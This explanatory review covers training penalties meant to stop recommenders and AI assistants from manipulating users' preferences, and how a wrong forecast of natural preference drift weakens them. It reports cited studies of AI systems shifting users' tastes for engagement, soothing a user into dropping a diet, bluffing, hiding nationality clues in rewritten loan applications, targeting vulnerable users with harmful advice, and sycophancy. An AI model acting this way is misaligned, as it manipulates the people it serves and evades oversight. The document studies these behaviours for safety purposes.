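# Penalising AI influence on human preferences when the model of preference change is wrong

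## Preferences that a system can change, and why designers penalise changing them

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees, while AI assistants answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks for their users. Both act on an estimate of what the user wants, but they also affect what the user wants, because people form their tastes partly from what they come across. Some researchers therefore propose a penalty that lowers the system's score during training when the user's preferences move away from where they would have gone without the system. Nobody can observe where those preferences would have gone, so the designer has to forecast it with a model of how preferences change. If that model is wrong, the penalty may fail to discourage manipulation, or may discourage a change that the user had good reason to make.

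### How a system alters what its user wants

"Preference" has a broad meaning in this field. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) include any mental process, conscious or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something, so habits and emotional reactions count as well as considered goals. They also describe how preferences shape behaviour, how behaviour often shapes preferences in turn, and how the environment in which people choose affects both. A recommender supplies much of that environment. It infers a taste from clicks, offers more of the same and collects more clicks, and after some months the taste may have grown stronger.

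Much of the evidence that preferences can be changed is older than modern AI. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect it from psychology and economics. After choosing between two options, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak. They also view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, although the odds are the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that even asking people what they want helps to form the answer, which complicates any design that has to measure preferences.

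Experimental evidence also comes from a live platform. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X in 2023 to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Nearly 5,000 people took part, and the effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). This was probably because users kept following the accounts they had picked up under the algorithm, according to a summary from the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works. That may be why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, in which researchers switched the algorithm off, found no political effect. The X experiment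 found no change in which party people identified with, and it did not establish whether anything in the algorithm's training had rewarded the shift in opinion.

*Preference dynamics* are the way a person's preferences change over time, with or without a system acting on them. Suppose someone who uses a news feed grows more interested in politics during an election year. The growth that would have happened anyway is *natural drift*, and the growth the feed caused is an *induced shift*. Induced shifts can be welcome; people use tutoring software and therapy chatbots partly to change their own preferences. To tell induced shift from drift, researchers ask how the user's preferences would have developed under an *inaction policy*, where a policy is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation and the inaction policy is to do nothing.

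### Why it pays to make people easier to please

Recommenders traditionally aimed to satisfy the user's current desires. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement instead, typically with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose the actions that bring the most total reward. The user's future tastes then affect the total, because some tastes yield more engagement than others. For example, the platform may hold more material for one interest than for another, or a person with a strong taste may click more than a person with a mild one. A policy that moves users towards the tastes it can most easily serve will therefore collect more reward later. Training can produce such a policy without any engineer intending it, because it can exploit the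 way users change just as it exploits other regularities in the environment.

Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated platform. Its artificial users chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could earn more engagement from them. A policy trained for long-term engagement moved users towards one such set of tastes. It scored 7.49 when judged by the tastes users had at each moment, compared with 5.71 for a policy that maximised only immediate engagement. Judged by the users' initial tastes, the scores were −0.08 and 1.99 respectively. Users ended up engaged with material that they would originally have found worthless. The researchers designed the simulation to expose the incentive to change users' tastes, and they acknowledge that not every real setting need have it.

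A system might also push users in directions other than convenience. If the operator has a commercial or political stake, personalised systems could slowly move users towards whatever benefits the operator, which *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls "preference laundering".

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving an AI assistant. Alice has health problems, and she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which satisfies her more than continually encouraging good habits would. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and really is satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this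 outcome when she made her original request.

It is less clear how strong this tendency is in current assistants. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours the kinds of answers that people rate highly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), this may reward models for manipulating users. The report also describes mixed results on whether tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. Some studies found a gain of about three percentage points, while others found little or none.

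Making the system short-sighted again does not always remove the incentive. The 2024 paper gives the counterexample of clickbait, which increases engagement now but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it. A longer horizon lets the system account for the later loss of trust, but it also makes possible slower kinds of influence that a short-sighted system could not carry out.

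### A model in which the user is part of the environment

The standard model for this sort of training is the Markov decision process. It has states of the world, *s*, and actions, *a*. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which stays the same throughout, scores each step. The best policy has the highest expected total score.

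Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a variable θ for the person's evaluating state, meaning anything in the person's head that affects how they judge what the system does. It covers preferences but also beliefs and emotions, because the methods that learn rewards from human feedback cannot cleanly separate them. The two functions become:

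- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so that an action changes the person's evaluating state as well as the world;
- R(s, a, s′; θ), so that the score of a step depends on which evaluating state does the scoring.

The system's actions now alter the judge along with the thing judged. One and the same step can score well by one θ and badly by another, and "the highest total score" has no definite meaning until somebody decides whose verdict counts. Recommenders trained on long-run engagement embody one answer. Each click comes from the user as the user is at that moment, so the quantity they maximise is, roughly, the sum over all steps *t* of

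R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*, one of eight objectives they compare. They also address a natural objection from readers trained in the standard model, which is that θ could be included in the state of the world and the model used as before. They reply that this either produces real-time reward again or leaves open the original question of whose judgement counts.

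π denotes a policy and π₀ denotes the inaction policy. Natural drift is the probability distribution over sequences of θ that π₀ produces. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution from π₀, and an objective creates an *incentive* to influence if every policy optimal for that objective influences the person.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's central example has a single state of the world and a user called Bob, who starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which leaves him with his original preferences or returns him to them. The scores per step are these:

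| Who does the scoring | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original preferences | −100 | 10 |
| Bob with his altered preferences | 100 | −100 |

Under real-time reward over H steps, a system that always shows the content loses 100 at the first step, which the original Bob judges, and gains 100 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps, which the altered Bob judges, for a total of 100H − 200. A system that always does nothing gets 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but influence scores higher over three (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100). For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy influences Bob at every step from the first, even though the original Bob wants it never to influence him.

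Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for deterministic models with two evaluating states and no way back from the second to the first. If the average long-run reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, by any margin, influence becomes optimal over a long enough horizon, because the permanent gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss from persuasion.

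A critic can reply that if conversion were truly bad for Bob, the original Bob's −100 should grow with the number of years he stands to lose. But the altered Bob may then raise his own scores, and the two could keep raising them indefinitely. A bolder critic accepts the result and says that Bob is better off converted if the scores are right. That requires adding up satisfaction across time and treating 100 points to one Bob as worth the same as 100 points to the other. Philosophers dispute both steps. The bolder critic may still be right, but the case for converting Bob depends on how much one Bob's points are worth relative to the other's, and it is hard to see how ratings or clicks could settle that.

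### What counts as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she does not want the nudge. Once energised, she wants it, even for future times when she will be tired and resent it. Many people who object to what happens to Bob will find the trainer harmless or even admirable. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, the model must leave out whatever makes one of them manipulation.

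Writers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats secrecy as the mark of AI manipulation, in which the system covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Franklin and colleagues review other accounts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice, so on his view a system that was open about its goal could still be manipulative. The economist Richard Thaler objects to "sludge", techniques that discourage people from acting in their own interest. Franklin and colleagues themselves give weight to people's preferences about how their preferences form, and they distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation.

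The same behaviour can count as manipulation under one of these accounts but not under another. If Alice's assistant had told her that its training rewards her satisfaction, it would have had no hidden objective, but it might still have soothed her into giving up a diet she needed. Most of the accounts fit a loose definition of manipulation as changing what people want by means they would object to if they understood them, but this definition is too imprecise to compute.

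### The general form of the penalty

A penalty on preference change lets the designer put off that dispute. The thinking in the 2022 recommender paper is frankly cautious: "we don't know what good shifts are", so pick some course of change that seems safe and charge the system for departing from it. Keeping users exactly as they began would be the simplest such course, but people change without any help from software. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants tied to their users' historical preferences could slow the evolution of a whole society's values. Natural drift is the more forgiving standard, and with it the objective takes the form

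J(π) = V(π) − λ · D(π, F)

Here V(π) is the value of the task under policy π, such as expected engagement or satisfaction. F is the forecast of natural drift, and D measures how far the user's preferences under π depart from F. The number λ, the *penalty strength*, sets how much task value the designer will give up to avoid a unit of departure. Designs differ in how they measure departure and what they use for F.

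Bob shows the formula at work. Let D count the steps at which his evaluating state differs from the forecast, and set λ at 90. If F correctly predicts that Bob, left alone, would keep his original preferences, then influencing him over three steps earns 100 but incurs two charges of 90, for a total of −80. Doing nothing still earns 30, so the system leaves Bob alone. (The same penalty would also keep the trainer from nudging Diana.)

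The scores depend on the forecast F, which comes from a *preference-dynamics model* that the designer has usually fitted to records of past behaviour. The model is *misspecified* if its form or its fitted values do not match how people's preferences really change. Suppose it wrongly predicts that Bob would have become a conspiracy theorist on his own after the first step. Influencing him then matches the forecast, so it incurs no penalty and scores the full 100. Leaving him alone departs from the forecast at two steps and scores 30 − 180 = −150, so the penalty now favours converting him.

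## How a forecast of natural change enters the objective

In Bob's case, the forecast was a single guess about whether he would become a conspiracy theorist on his own. A recommender platform needs a forecast for every user at every step, and must base each one on clicks because it never observes preferences directly. In 2022, two research groups published designs that use such forecasts and tested them only in simulation. One design subtracts a penalty when users' tastes depart from the forecast. The other scores the system as though users' tastes had followed the forecast, even if the system changed them.

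### Learning from slates and clicks

The penalty comes from the 2022 recommender paper by Carroll and colleagues, which starts from records of what a platform showed its users and what they chose. At each step *t* the recommender presents a *slate*, a list of items, and the user chooses one. A vector x describes each item and a vector u describes the user's preferences. Their dot product x·u is the engagement value of the item to that user. In the experiments both vectors are directions on a circle, so the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when the item matches the user's taste exactly and −1 when it is the opposite.

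The designer has to supply a *choice model*, which gives the probability that a user with preferences u picks a particular item. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one from economics, the conditional logit:

P(x | slate, u) ∝ P(x in slate) · exp(β x·u)

A higher β means that the user picks favourites more consistently. A neural network takes the history of slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences, which the choice model turns into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices, so it learns whatever preferences would best explain the clicks if the choice model were right. Carroll and colleagues consider some assumption about how preferences affect choices almost unavoidable, since the designer would otherwise have to infer both the preferences and their effect on behaviour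 from the same clicks.

The trained network can then simulate a recommender that nobody has deployed:

1. The network estimates the user's next preferences from the history so far.
2. The new recommender produces a slate.
3. The network simulates the user's choice from that slate.
4. The simulated slate and choice join the history, and the cycle repeats.

Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences at each future step. The forecast is more likely to hold for a new recommender if the records come from many different older recommenders.

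The designer forecasts natural drift by running the same simulation with a harmless recommender. Carroll and colleagues would like to know how people's preferences would develop if they could see and digest all the available content, rather than only a small, biased slate. Nobody can collect data from such people, so the researchers use a recommender that shows a random selection, although a random feed may not be a fair substitute for having no feed.

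During training, the system has already acted on the simulated user by the time it is scored, but the designer needs to know how that same user would have developed from the start under random slates. A second network therefore estimates the user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third predicts how those preferences would have developed under random slates. This loses some information, because the second network recovers only the initial preferences and not the rest of the user's state of mind, such as what they expected the feed to contain.

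### From the forecast to the penalty

The penalty compares two valuations of the items that the user actually picks:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ(policy) − xₜ·uₜ(safe)]

Here xₜ is the item picked under the recommender's policy, uₜ(policy) is the user's preferences by that point, and uₜ(safe) is the preferences the user would have had under the baseline. Suppose a recommender has moved a user's taste to 270° on the circle when natural drift would have taken it to 80°. If the user picks an item at 270°, its value is 1 under their actual preferences and about −0.98 under the preferences they would have had, so this step adds about 1.98 to D.

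D measures how much the recommender's engagement depends on the shift in the user's taste. It is therefore not a distance in the usual sense, and a shift that the recommender doesn't benefit from can go unpenalised. If the same user picks an item at 80°, the step contributes −1.98, which counts in the recommender's favour. An item at 175° lies halfway between the two tastes and contributes nothing, although the user's taste has moved just as far. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace D.

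They apply the penalty with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is natural drift under the random recommender. Let A be total engagement judged by the user's current preferences, B the value of the same items judged by the initial preferences, and C their value judged by the natural-drift preferences. The two penalties are then A − B and A − C, and with strengths ν₁ and ν₂ the objective becomes:

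A − ν₁(A − B) − ν₂(A − C) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)A + ν₁B + ν₂C

Setting both strengths to one third gives the three terms equal weight, which is what Carroll and colleagues did in their experiments. Multiplying by three changes nothing about which policy is best, so the recommender simply maximises A + B + C. The algebra also exposes a trap for anyone who thinks that a stronger penalty is always safer. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to more than 1, the weight on A turns negative, and the recommender gains by showing people things that they currently dislike. (Anyone implementing the method should also know that the pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds D to the reward, while the derivation beside it subtracts D. The subtraction must be the intended version.)

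Carroll and colleagues present the mixture as a hedge, since they don't know which of the three valuations is right.

In practice the learned user model would simulate the users on whom the recommender trains and supply the forecast of natural drift for C. An error in the model could therefore distort both the recommender's measured effect and the standard the designer uses to judge that effect.

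### What the penalty achieved in simulation

Carroll and colleagues used simulated users because real users never reveal their true preferences, which leaves nothing to check the method against. They adapted the users' behaviour from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. At each step, a user balances staying true to current tastes against adopting tastes that the feed will satisfy more easily, and expects future feeds to resemble the present one. The users' tastes began around 130°. The long-term recommender drove them towards more predictable tastes near 270°, while natural drift took most of them towards a smaller peak in consistency near 80°.

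The researchers generated 10,000 interaction records of ten steps each, and used 7,500 to train the user model and 2,500 to validate it. To test the penalty separately from any errors in that model, they also ran a version in which both training and scoring had access to the true dynamics. These "oracle" results are averages over 1,000 simulated trajectories:

| Recommender | Judged by current tastes (A) | Judged by initial tastes (B) | Judged by natural-drift tastes (C) |
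|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 2.21 points, or about 30%. This left it with less engagement than even the short-sighted recommender without a penalty, though the paper calls the loss slight. However, users would have valued the content far more, judged by both their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed through natural drift.

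The gains in B and C are weaker evidence than they look, because training was maximising those same quantities. They show that the recommender could be rated much higher by the users' other selves for a moderate loss of engagement, but not that the users were better off. The paper's plots of where tastes ended up are more informative, and they show that tastes stayed closer to both baselines under the penalised long-term recommender. The short-sighted recommender behaved somewhat arbitrarily with the penalty, since it couldn't plan for the later penalties its choices would bring. The long-term recommender still benefited from the penalty when the learned user model replaced the true one.

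### Scoring the system as if it had no influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose an objective that gives the system no incentive to pursue rewards by changing the user's preferences. They call a part of the world *delicate* if designers find it hard to say what should happen to it and deliberate interference can easily do harm. Preferences are delicate because there may be no defensible way to rank the tastes people ought to have. The rest of the world, such as how much bandwidth a platform uses, is *robust*, and the system may pursue rewards through it as usual.

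Their method relies on a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. Showing an article can earn a click directly. It can also change the reader's taste, and the new taste can earn more clicks later. Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues established that a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if the diagram contains a path from the system's action through that variable to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the path that runs through preferences when they calculate the training reward:

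1. The designer picks a default action and forecasts how the user's preferences would develop if the system took it.
2. For each action that the system might take instead, a simulation works out the effects on the robust part of the world.
3. The simulation calculates the reward with the forecast preferences substituted for the ones that the action would have produced.
4. Training favours the actions that score best on this substituted reward.

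If a is the action, ā the default action and Z the user's preferences, ordinary training maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), while a *path-specific objective* maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)). The user's real preferences still respond to a, but the system gets no reward for changing them.

If the forecast correctly predicts that Bob would keep his original preferences, a path-specific objective scores every step by those preferences. Showing him conspiracy content three times scores −300 and leaving him alone scores 30. The same calculation works over any number of steps, with no penalty strength to choose. By contrast, with the penalty that subtracted λ for each step at which Bob differed from the forecast, λ had to exceed 35 to protect him over three steps and about 78 over ten.

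Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent on its way to an ice-cream cone. The long route gives a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short route gives 10, but someone is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes them. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the training reward is calculated as if pushing did not clear the short route, so the agent takes the long one.

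But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. A recommender with a path-specific objective would likewise serve a new interest that its user had picked up elsewhere, or one that the recommender had caused by accident. When the agent in the ice-cream example acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then took the short route, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

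### Three ways to supply the forecast

The designer still has to decide what to substitute for the user's preferences, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three options. In the table, sₜ is the current robust state, zₜ is the user's current preferences, and z̄ is the value substituted for those preferences *n* steps ahead.

| Baseline | Formal choice | Meaning | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
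| Policy | z̄ drawn from p(zₜ₊ₙ \| sₜ, zₜ) under a trusted policy | Preferences develop as they would if the trusted policy took over | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State | z̄ drawn from a chosen rule p̂(zₜ₊ₙ \| sₜ, zₜ) | Preferences follow a trend that the designer specifies directly | The designer knows how preferences usually develop |
| Fixed state | z̄ = zₜ | Preferences stay as they are | The designer can record them and expects little change |

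Farquhar and colleagues regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the others as approximations for when simulation is impractical. The trusted policy could be the inaction policy or the random recommender of Carroll and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues also use initial preferences, which are a fixed-state baseline that never updates. An older proposal by Everitt and colleagues, to learn a model of a person's preferences, freeze it and let it determine the system's rewards, also amounts to a fixed-state baseline.

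Whichever baseline the designer chooses, it must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. Otherwise the system can earn reward by changing the forecast, and it again has an incentive to influence preferences. For example, if the designer used the system's own policy as the trusted policy and let the forecast follow that policy's actual effects, the objective would reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning.

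### Drift that remains without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on preferences using a simulated platform from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and neural networks choose articles they predict users will click on. Users who click become more likely to return, and users grow more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, the training procedure copies the most successful networks over the least successful ones. Predictable users are easier to serve, so this selection favours networks that make their users more predictable.

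The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty to the platform as robust, reasoning that a platform may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change its users' tastes. They then calculated each network's selection score with substituted preferences. The fixed-state version used the users' initial preferences. The policy version used the preferences that would have developed under uniformly random recommendations, and the state version assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly stronger at every step.

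Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

Preferences still drifted in every version. They drifted somewhat under a policy that chose articles at random, because these users always grow fonder of what they see. They drifted faster under an accurate recommender, which repeatedly shows people the same favourite topics. Removing a recommender's incentive to change tastes therefore can't stop accurate recommendations from changing them on such a platform.

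Farquhar and colleagues therefore hold that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do it much harm. Preferences on the simulated platform are delicate but not stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many competing directions. They also admit that stability is hard to prove, although a single example can show instability.

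### Penalising a shift or removing the incentive for it

Farquhar and colleagues raise the possibility that the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. Under a path-specific objective, the recommender gets no credit for later clicks caused by radicalisation, but it may still show the content to get immediate clicks. A penalty with an accurate forecast offers more protection in this case, because it would count the user's radicalisation against the recommender whether or not the recommender had an incentive to cause it.

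The penalty also gives the recommender an incentive to reverse changes that the forecast missed. Suppose a user takes up cooking because a new partner loves it, and the forecast did not account for the partner. The user's interests now differ from the forecast, so the recommender can improve its score by drawing them back to their old ones. Under a path-specific objective, it would gain nothing from doing so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish a system that does not intend to influence something from one that tries to avoid influencing it or tries to keep it constant.

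The two designs become more similar as the penalty of Carroll and colleagues grows stronger. With natural drift as the only baseline and strength λ, their objective is (1 − λ)A + λC, so at λ = 1 only C is left, which values each item solely by the natural-drift preferences. But the influenced user still picks the items, so the recommender can gain by changing those picks if the new ones would also have pleased the uninfluenced user. A path-specific objective removes this incentive because it also uses the forecast preferences to simulate the clicks.

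Both designs depend on a model of the user. Beyond a single step, designers can't measure a path-specific effect by experiment. They would need a user who had experienced all the action's other effects but whose preferences had developed as though the system had never taken that action, and no such user exists outside a simulation. They also need to draw the diagram correctly, estimate mental states they can only partly observe, and make an ethical decision about which parts of a person count as delicate.

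### From simulated users towards language models

It isn't clear that anyone has since tried either design on real users or on language-model assistants. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives again in two toy games. In one, a player who is usually strong but occasionally weak chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees that choice before deciding whether to attack. Ordinary training taught the player to bluff by defending when weak. When the researchers removed the player's influence on the opponent from its training, the player learned to behave honestly.

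In their other game, the player could earn rewards only by sending a signal that helped someone else guess a hidden number. The path-specific objective removed this source of reward, so the player learned nothing. An alternative that checked each policy for deception and blocked only the deceptive ones learned the best honest policy in both games. This matters for assistants whose job is to change people's minds. A tutor trained to ignore every effect on its pupil's beliefs would have no reason to teach, so its designers would have to treat the pupil's preferences as delicate, but not all of the pupil's beliefs.

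A related way of removing incentives has been tested on language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. The agent gets no reward from the later consequences themselves, so training gives it no incentive to control them. The paper describes the frozen preference model of Everitt and colleagues as a special case of this approach. However, *MONA* does not forecast anyone's preferences, and its language-model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks with no users whose preferences could change.

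One of those tasks shows why a baseline has to be independent of the system's actions. The agent first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewritten text. It learned to hide clues to the nationality in its wording under ordinary training, but not under MONA. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with how well a frozen model did using the rewritten text, the clues came back, because the agent could again benefit from its effect on the next step. MONA also can't prevent a harmful action that is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which an assistant tells users what they already believe instead of the truth.

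Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments closest to the original problem, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users, some of whom would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as substance abuse. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise and target them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers tried mixing safety data into the training and using another model to filter out problematic conversations, but both remedies had limited success and in some settings led to subtler manipulation.

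Neither remedy used a forecast of how the users would have changed on their own. A penalty based on such a forecast might have done better, but Carroll and colleagues define D as an average, and harm to one user in fifty would barely change an average over all users. To catch this kind of manipulation, a designer would have to calculate the penalty separately for the users most at risk, which requires a forecast accurate enough for each of them.

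## How an error in the forecast produces missed manipulation or blocked change

A designer who forecasts every user's natural drift must expect some forecasts to be wrong. *Missed manipulation* occurs when a forecast is too close to where the system is taking the user, so that manipulation is counted as natural drift and the penalty fails to discourage it. The opposite error, *blocked legitimate change*, occurs when the penalty falls on a change that the user would have undergone anyway or has good reason to welcome. In the 2022 recommender simulation, a single model made both errors at once.

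### How the error enters the penalty

The penalty of Carroll and colleagues rests on the difference between two valuations of each chosen item:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ(policy) − xₜ·uₜ(safe)]

The designer has only a forecast of uₜ(safe). Write it as uₜ(safe) + eₜ, where eₜ is its error at step *t*. The distance that the designer calculates is then

D̂ = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ(policy) − xₜ·(uₜ(safe) + eₜ)] = D − Σₜ E[xₜ·eₜ]

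If the forecast errs towards the items that the system gets the user to pick, xₜ·eₜ is positive and the calculated distance is too small, so the penalty for moving the user is too small. If the forecast errs away from those items, xₜ·eₜ is negative and the penalty is too large. An error at right angles to the items has no effect.

In the earlier example, a recommender moved a user's taste to 270° when natural drift would have taken it to 80°. Picking an item at 270° should add about 1.98 to D, but with a forecast of 200° it adds only 0.66. A forecast of 100° is also wrong, but it adds the correct amount because 80° and 100° are equally far from 270°. If the user would have reached 270° without the recommender, a forecast of 80° adds 1.98 to D even though the recommender changed nothing.

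The designer can't rely on such errors to average out, because training selects the items. Training maximises the true score plus λ Σₜ E[xₜ·eₜ], so between two policies with the same true score, it favours the one that the forecast error makes look more harmless.

### Three policies and two forecasts

A smaller example makes it easier to follow the effect on the designer's choice. A platform measures a user's interest in some topic on a 100-point scale, and it can adopt policy A, policy B or inaction. Interest rises by 20 points under A and by 6 under B. The task value is 10 for A, 7 for B and 3 for inaction. The penalty is the absolute gap between the actual shift and the forecast drift, with a penalty strength of 0.5 per point:

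score = task value − 0.5 × |actual shift − forecast drift|

The gap is zero under inaction, because whatever happens to the user then is natural drift by definition. Unlike D, this penalty applies both when a policy leaves the user short of the forecast and when it moves the user past it.

| Policy | Task value | Actual shift | Score with a forecast of 4 | Score with a forecast of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
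| A | 10 | 20 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| Inaction | 3 | Same as natural drift | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the user's interest would naturally have risen by 4 points. Policy A pushes it 16 points beyond that, and B wins if the forecast is correct. If the forecast is 18 points instead, A's push appears to be only 2 points, so A wins with a score of 9 and the penalty misses the manipulation.

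Now suppose the true figure is 18, because the user was about to become an enthusiast anyway. Policy A roughly matches that change and is the right choice. A forecast of 4 leads to policy B instead, which leaves the user 12 points short of where they would have ended up alone. With the correct forecast, B would score 1, worse than doing nothing.

The platform's choice between A and B changes at a forecast of 10, where both score 5. If the true drift is 4, overestimating it by more than 6 points makes the platform pick the manipulative policy. If the true drift is 18, underestimating it by more than 8 points makes the platform hold the user back.

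A forecast that is right on average can also lead to the wrong policy for many people. Suppose half the users would have drifted by 4 points and the other half by 18, and the designer forecasts 11 for everyone. Policy A scores 5.5 and B scores 4.5, so the platform adopts A for all users, which manipulates the first group although it suits the second.

The designer also could not detect the mistake from the platform's own records. If the designer forecasts a rise of 18 points in the user's interest and deploys A, it rises by 20. If the designer forecasts a rise of 4 and deploys B, it rises by 6. Both forecasts look only 2 points out, because the designer used each wrong forecast to choose a policy whose result would seem to confirm it. To discover the error, the designer would have to leave some comparable users alone and see what happened to them.

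### When the model mispredicts the system's effect

So far the designer has known what each policy does to the user. Before deployment, that has to be predicted too, and usually with the same model. Let rₜ be the error in the predicted preferences under the new policy. If the model gets the user's picks right, the calculated distance becomes

D̂ = D + Σₜ E[xₜ·rₜ] − Σₜ E[xₜ·eₜ]

In the running example, suppose the forecast of 4 points of natural drift is correct, but the model predicts that A will raise the user's interest by 8 points rather than 20. The calculated gap is only 4, so A scores 8 and beats B. A would beat B with any predicted shift below 12. Now suppose the forecast is still correct and the model gets A right, but it predicts a shift of 16 for B. B then scores 1 instead of 6, so inaction wins with 3 and the user loses B's service.

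The two errors can cancel. If a model overestimates how fast everyone's tastes change, both with and without the system, it may still get D about right. The errors add up if the model underestimates the system's effect and overestimates natural drift in the same direction.

An error in the predicted effect also distorts the task value when that value is engagement judged by current tastes. Subtracting λ times the penalty removes part of this distortion and leaves (1 − λ) Σₜ E[xₜ·rₜ] in the score. Raising λ, up to 1, therefore makes the score less sensitive to errors about the system's effect but more sensitive to errors about natural drift.

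The system's effect is hard to predict because the model has to extrapolate. A new recommender produces sequences of slates and clicks that no earlier recommender produced, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be less accurate if the new recommender differs strongly from those in the records. The model is therefore likely to be least reliable for a recommender that influences people in a new way, which is where the penalty is most needed.

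Forecasts of natural drift face a similar difficulty, since they describe how preferences would change under a recommender that may never have operated. The network that estimated how particular users would have developed under random slates did somewhat worse than the researchers' other networks. The researchers think this was probably because it had only a rough estimate of each user's starting point and because the random recommender differed from those in the data. The difference was small, though, because half of the simulated records came from a recommender that showed the random slate 80% of the time. The test was therefore easier than it would be on a real platform.

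### Why the forecast goes wrong

Preferences change for reasons that a click record may not contain, and Kanwal and Tran review several. People often plan to wait for a larger reward over a smaller, earlier one while both are distant, then switch to the smaller one when it is close, although they have learned nothing new. Hunger and scarcity also push people towards immediate relief. A model that treated such a temporary state as a lasting preference would wrongly forecast that it will continue.

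The model can also have the wrong form. Some of the formal models in Kanwal and Tran's review assume that preferences change gradually, while others allow sudden switches. If a gradual model were fitted to someone who had just had a religious conversion, its predictions would lag behind the change, and much of the change would be attributed to what the person had been reading online.

More data does not necessarily correct the forecast. *MEMOIR* (2026), a paper on recommenders that track changing behaviour, measures how much Amazon users' reviews change over time in electronics and clothing. The mix of product categories differed by an average of 0.795 between neighbouring periods, on a measure that is 0 for identical mixes and at most 1. The typical user reviewed only new items in every period. A designer who assumed that such behaviour stays the same would be badly wrong, but these figures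 don't measure how anyone's preferences drift naturally. A person who has just bought a laptop may want something else next month without any change of taste, and Amazon's own recommendations may have caused some of the change.

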